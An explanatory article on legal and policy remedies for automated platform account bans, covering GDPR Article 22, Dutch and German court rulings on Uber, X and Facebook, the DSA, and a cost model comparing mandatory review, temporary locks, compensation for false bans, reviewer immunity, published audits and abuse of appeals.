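An older right in European privacy law closely fits automated bans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

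To rely on Article 22, a banned user has to show that no person meaningfully took part in the decision and that losing the account affected them significantly. A shop owner can show a significant effect more easily than someone who rarely logs in. If the user succeeds, Meta would probably reply that it needs automated bans to perform its contract with its other users. Even if a court accepts that, the user can still demand that a person review the ban. Article 22 is therefore unlikely to prohibit automated bans, but it could make an appeal decided by software alone unlawful.

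Dutch courts have applied Article 22 of the GDPR strictly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A year later the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X's software had made his account harder to find after misclassifying a post about European legislation on child abuse material as abuse material. The court held that X had breached both the DSA and Article 22. Mekić won less than €2 in damages for breach of contract, so the ruling did little to make such mistakes expensive for platforms.

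In two rulings of 29 July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook may forbid legal speech. But it struck down the terms under which Facebook had deleted two users' posts and suspended their accounts, because the terms gave users no fair procedure. Facebook had to commit itself to informing users about a deleted post, at least afterwards. Before suspending an account, it had to tell the user, give the reason, let them reply and then decide again. The court allowed only narrow exceptions.

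The German requirement to hear users before they lose their accounts gives them a much stronger right than the DSA does. A prior hearing would have helped a newspaper that could prove its job listings were real. It would be dangerous when an account has been hijacked, because the hijacker would receive the warning and could answer it in the owner's name. Because the DSA is meant to set uniform rules across the EU, it's not settled how much of the German requirement still applies.

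The lawsuit by Dutch digital rights and LGBTQ groups that GCN reported in November 2026 could test several of these rights. The claims under the DSA look easiest to prove, because the notices and rejected appeals show whether Meta gave reasons. To win under the GDPR, the groups have to find out who or what made each decision, and only Meta has those records. Discrimination is the hardest claim, since it requires a comparison with similar users who aren't LGBTQ. If a judge ordered Meta to disclose such data, it would provide evidence that no campaign has been able to collect. Since 2020, Dutch law has let organisations claim damages for a whole group, so a successful collective claim could cost a company far more than Mekić's did.

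### Review before every permanent ban

Most of these rights apply after the user has lost the account. The remaining proposals would change the platform's decision to ban, and they differ in which costs they affect. In the earlier model, a false ban cost the platform 5, a missed violation 95 and a review 3, and the platform banned users without review once it was more than 40% sure of a violation. A law requiring review would leave these costs unchanged but remove the option to ban users without one.

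Meta already gives a select few this protection through its cross-check programme, which lets it designate important civic organisations for human review before it acts against them. The Oversight Board (2026) asked in October why the programme had not included No Kings, the protest movement whose accounts Meta wrongly removed. According to The National, software had reacted to a spike in "reading" behaviour, so an employee would have found no forbidden post. The Board also criticised Meta for enforcing its fraud rules against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, without first sending the matter to its experts.

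Extending this to everyone would be expensive because of spam. Spending ten minutes reviewing each account Meta closed in the EU in half a year would have cost about $508 million, compared with $30 million for only those outside Account Integrity. Exempting every ban for spam or fake accounts would avoid most of this cost but leave out most false bans, since 63% of the accounts Meta restored had fallen under Account Integrity. Basing the exemption on the account's history would be better. Meta could still close a two-hour-old account automatically, while a ten-year-old profile with real friends could get a review whatever the accusation.

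The main objection to compulsory review is that reviewers may simply approve whatever the software decides. If a false ban still costs the company only 5, it has reason to buy the cheapest review the law allows, such as a tired contractor approving a decision every ten seconds. Meta could add that its newer software makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, so compulsory review would make decisions worse, but its unpublished tests don't establish that for bans. A review requirement does need to specify what the reviewer must see and be able to do, or it will lead to the symbolic involvement that the Amsterdam court found at Uber.

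### Suspension while someone checks

A temporary lock lets a platform stop possible abuse while it decides whether to ban the account, without permanently removing a user who may be innocent. SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued to the Oversight Board that platforms should suspend particular features first and treat a permanent ban as the last resort.

In the model, delay mattered a great deal. When a guilty account cost the platform 10 while it waited for a reviewer, the platform banned users unseen at 13% suspicion instead of 40%. Suppose a lock prevents that damage and costs the platform 0.5 in lost business and support requests for each innocent user. The platform then prefers a lock and a review to an immediate ban whenever

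3 + 0.5 × (1 − p) < 5 × (1 − p),

which means up to a suspicion of about 33%. That doesn't eliminate unseen bans, but it greatly reduces the reason to rush.

The objection is that platforms would lock many more people. With these numbers, a platform benefits from locking an account once the chance that its user is guilty reaches just 3.7%, and about 96% of the users just above that threshold would be innocent. A short lock is a nuisance for most of them, but Joe Thomas says a week without his Facebook pages cost his countertop business at least $25,000 worth of work. A lock with no time limit can also amount to a ban. Rave Temple waited ten months for its accounts.

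A deadline would address both problems. In an ordinary case, the account would reopen if the platform had not reviewed it within, for example, three days. In cases of suspected child abuse or threats to life, the account could stay locked, but the platform would pay a penalty for each further day. During any lock, users should still be able to download their photos and contacts, except for files under investigation, because withholding the rest protects nobody.

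### Compensation for false bans

Having to compensate users for false bans gives a company a financial reason to pay for good reviews of its bans. The DSA creates this incentive only in part, because Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act, such as a missing explanation, and a false ban isn't necessarily a breach.

A rough calculation shows how large the payment would have to be. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $3.33, and lawmakers want the platform to ban people without a review only when it is at least 95% sure. By the earlier formula, the average false ban must then cost the platform $3.33 ÷ 0.05, or about $67. If only one in five wrongly banned users gets a reversal, each reversal must cost it about $333. At Meta's 2025 rate of about 5.5 million restored EU accounts in half a year, the payments would total $1.8 billion over that period. That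 is more than three times the cost of reviewing every ban beforehand, so Meta would very probably start reviewing.

A platform that had to pay $333 for every ban it reversed might start rejecting valid appeals to avoid paying, so an outside body would have to decide who gets paid. Fraudsters could also open accounts designed to look suspicious and collect compensation when the platform closed them. Limiting compensation to one payment per verified person, and to accounts with some history, would prevent much of this.

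In the model, such payments do not lead platforms to leave more offenders alone, as long as review is affordable. The platform leaves an account open without review when the suspicion is below 3 ÷ 95, or about 3%, and this threshold does not depend on the cost of a false ban. Above it, more expensive false bans lead to more reviews. Victims of abuse would have reason to worry about more offenders being left alone if a review cost more than a false ban, or if reviewers became afraid to uphold a ban.

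In the United States, Section 230 and the First Amendment are obstacles to such a law, and large platforms have little reason to promise compensation in their terms of service.

### Protection for honest mistakes in review

If fear of liability makes reviewers uphold doubtful bans, lawmakers could reduce the penalty for a reviewer who mistakenly clears an account in good faith. Article 7 of the DSA contains a limited protection of this kind. A platform doesn't lose its immunity merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, but it must still act on what it finds.

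When reviewers in the model wrongly cleared one guilty account in ten, the platform banned users without review once it put their chance of guilt at about 14%. If legal risk makes up half of the platform's loss of 95 from a missed violation, and the law removes that half for accounts the platform has reviewed, that threshold rises to about 21%. The improvement is modest because legal protection doesn't reduce pressure from advertisers, parents or the press.

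Broad immunity for companies that review reported material could have defeated the claim in *Doe v. Twitter*, where Twitter's reply to the boy and his mother suggested that it had looked at the video and found no violation. A company could also run careless reviews just to get the immunity. A narrower rule would protect only a documented decision by a trained reviewer who had seen the file, and the protection would end when the victim or the police complained again. Even then, some victims would lose claims they have now, and it's not obvious that the benefit to users wrongly suspected of abuse would justify that.

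### Published audits

Measuring and publishing an error rate costs a platform little. If two auditors earning $50 an hour each spend half an hour on every ban in a sample of 1,000, the audit costs $50,000 for one rule. The company might prefer not to know the result, because plaintiffs and regulators could use a documented problem against it.

An audit gives a platform a reason to reduce false bans only if somebody reacts to the results. Advertisers might not mind if a tenth of a platform's bans for child exploitation were wrong, and some parents might approve of the strictness. The main effect of audits would probably be to let regulators limit false bans, which they can do only if someone measures them. Audits also need to count missed violations, because otherwise a company could lower its published rate of false bans by leaving abusers alone. Offenders would learn very little from either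 rate if the company kept its thresholds and methods secret.

The independent auditor in Meta's settlement with the American states could also re-examine a random sample of the accounts Meta acts against because it thinks their owners are under 13. This small addition would give states a first estimate of how many teenagers and adults lost their accounts by mistake.

### When real offenders appeal

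Every improvement in appeals also helps people who deserved their bans. About 10.2 million appeals against Meta's EU bans in the first half of 2025 did not lead to a restored account. Some of those users were surely innocent, but many must have been spammers or worse. From 2027, people who appeal will be able to write explanations and attach files, and AI can produce a persuasive story and a convincing fake document in seconds.

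This matters less if the account stays locked during the appeal, because an offender then gains nothing from delay and can succeed only if a reviewer makes a mistake. Reviewers should give more weight to records the platform already holds, such as login histories and old posts, than to files the user sends, because outsiders can't easily forge those records. The DSA also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing appeals from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones.

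A refundable deposit would discourage bulk appeals too, and Fiala and Husovec's experiment suggests that one can improve decisions. But spammers could treat a small deposit as a business expense, while a large one would keep out teenagers and people who lost their income along with their account. An identity check is a better filter against one person filing thousands of appeals, although it gives Meta more personal data and doesn't help users without documents. A platform could accept other evidence from these users, such as a login from a phone they have used for years.
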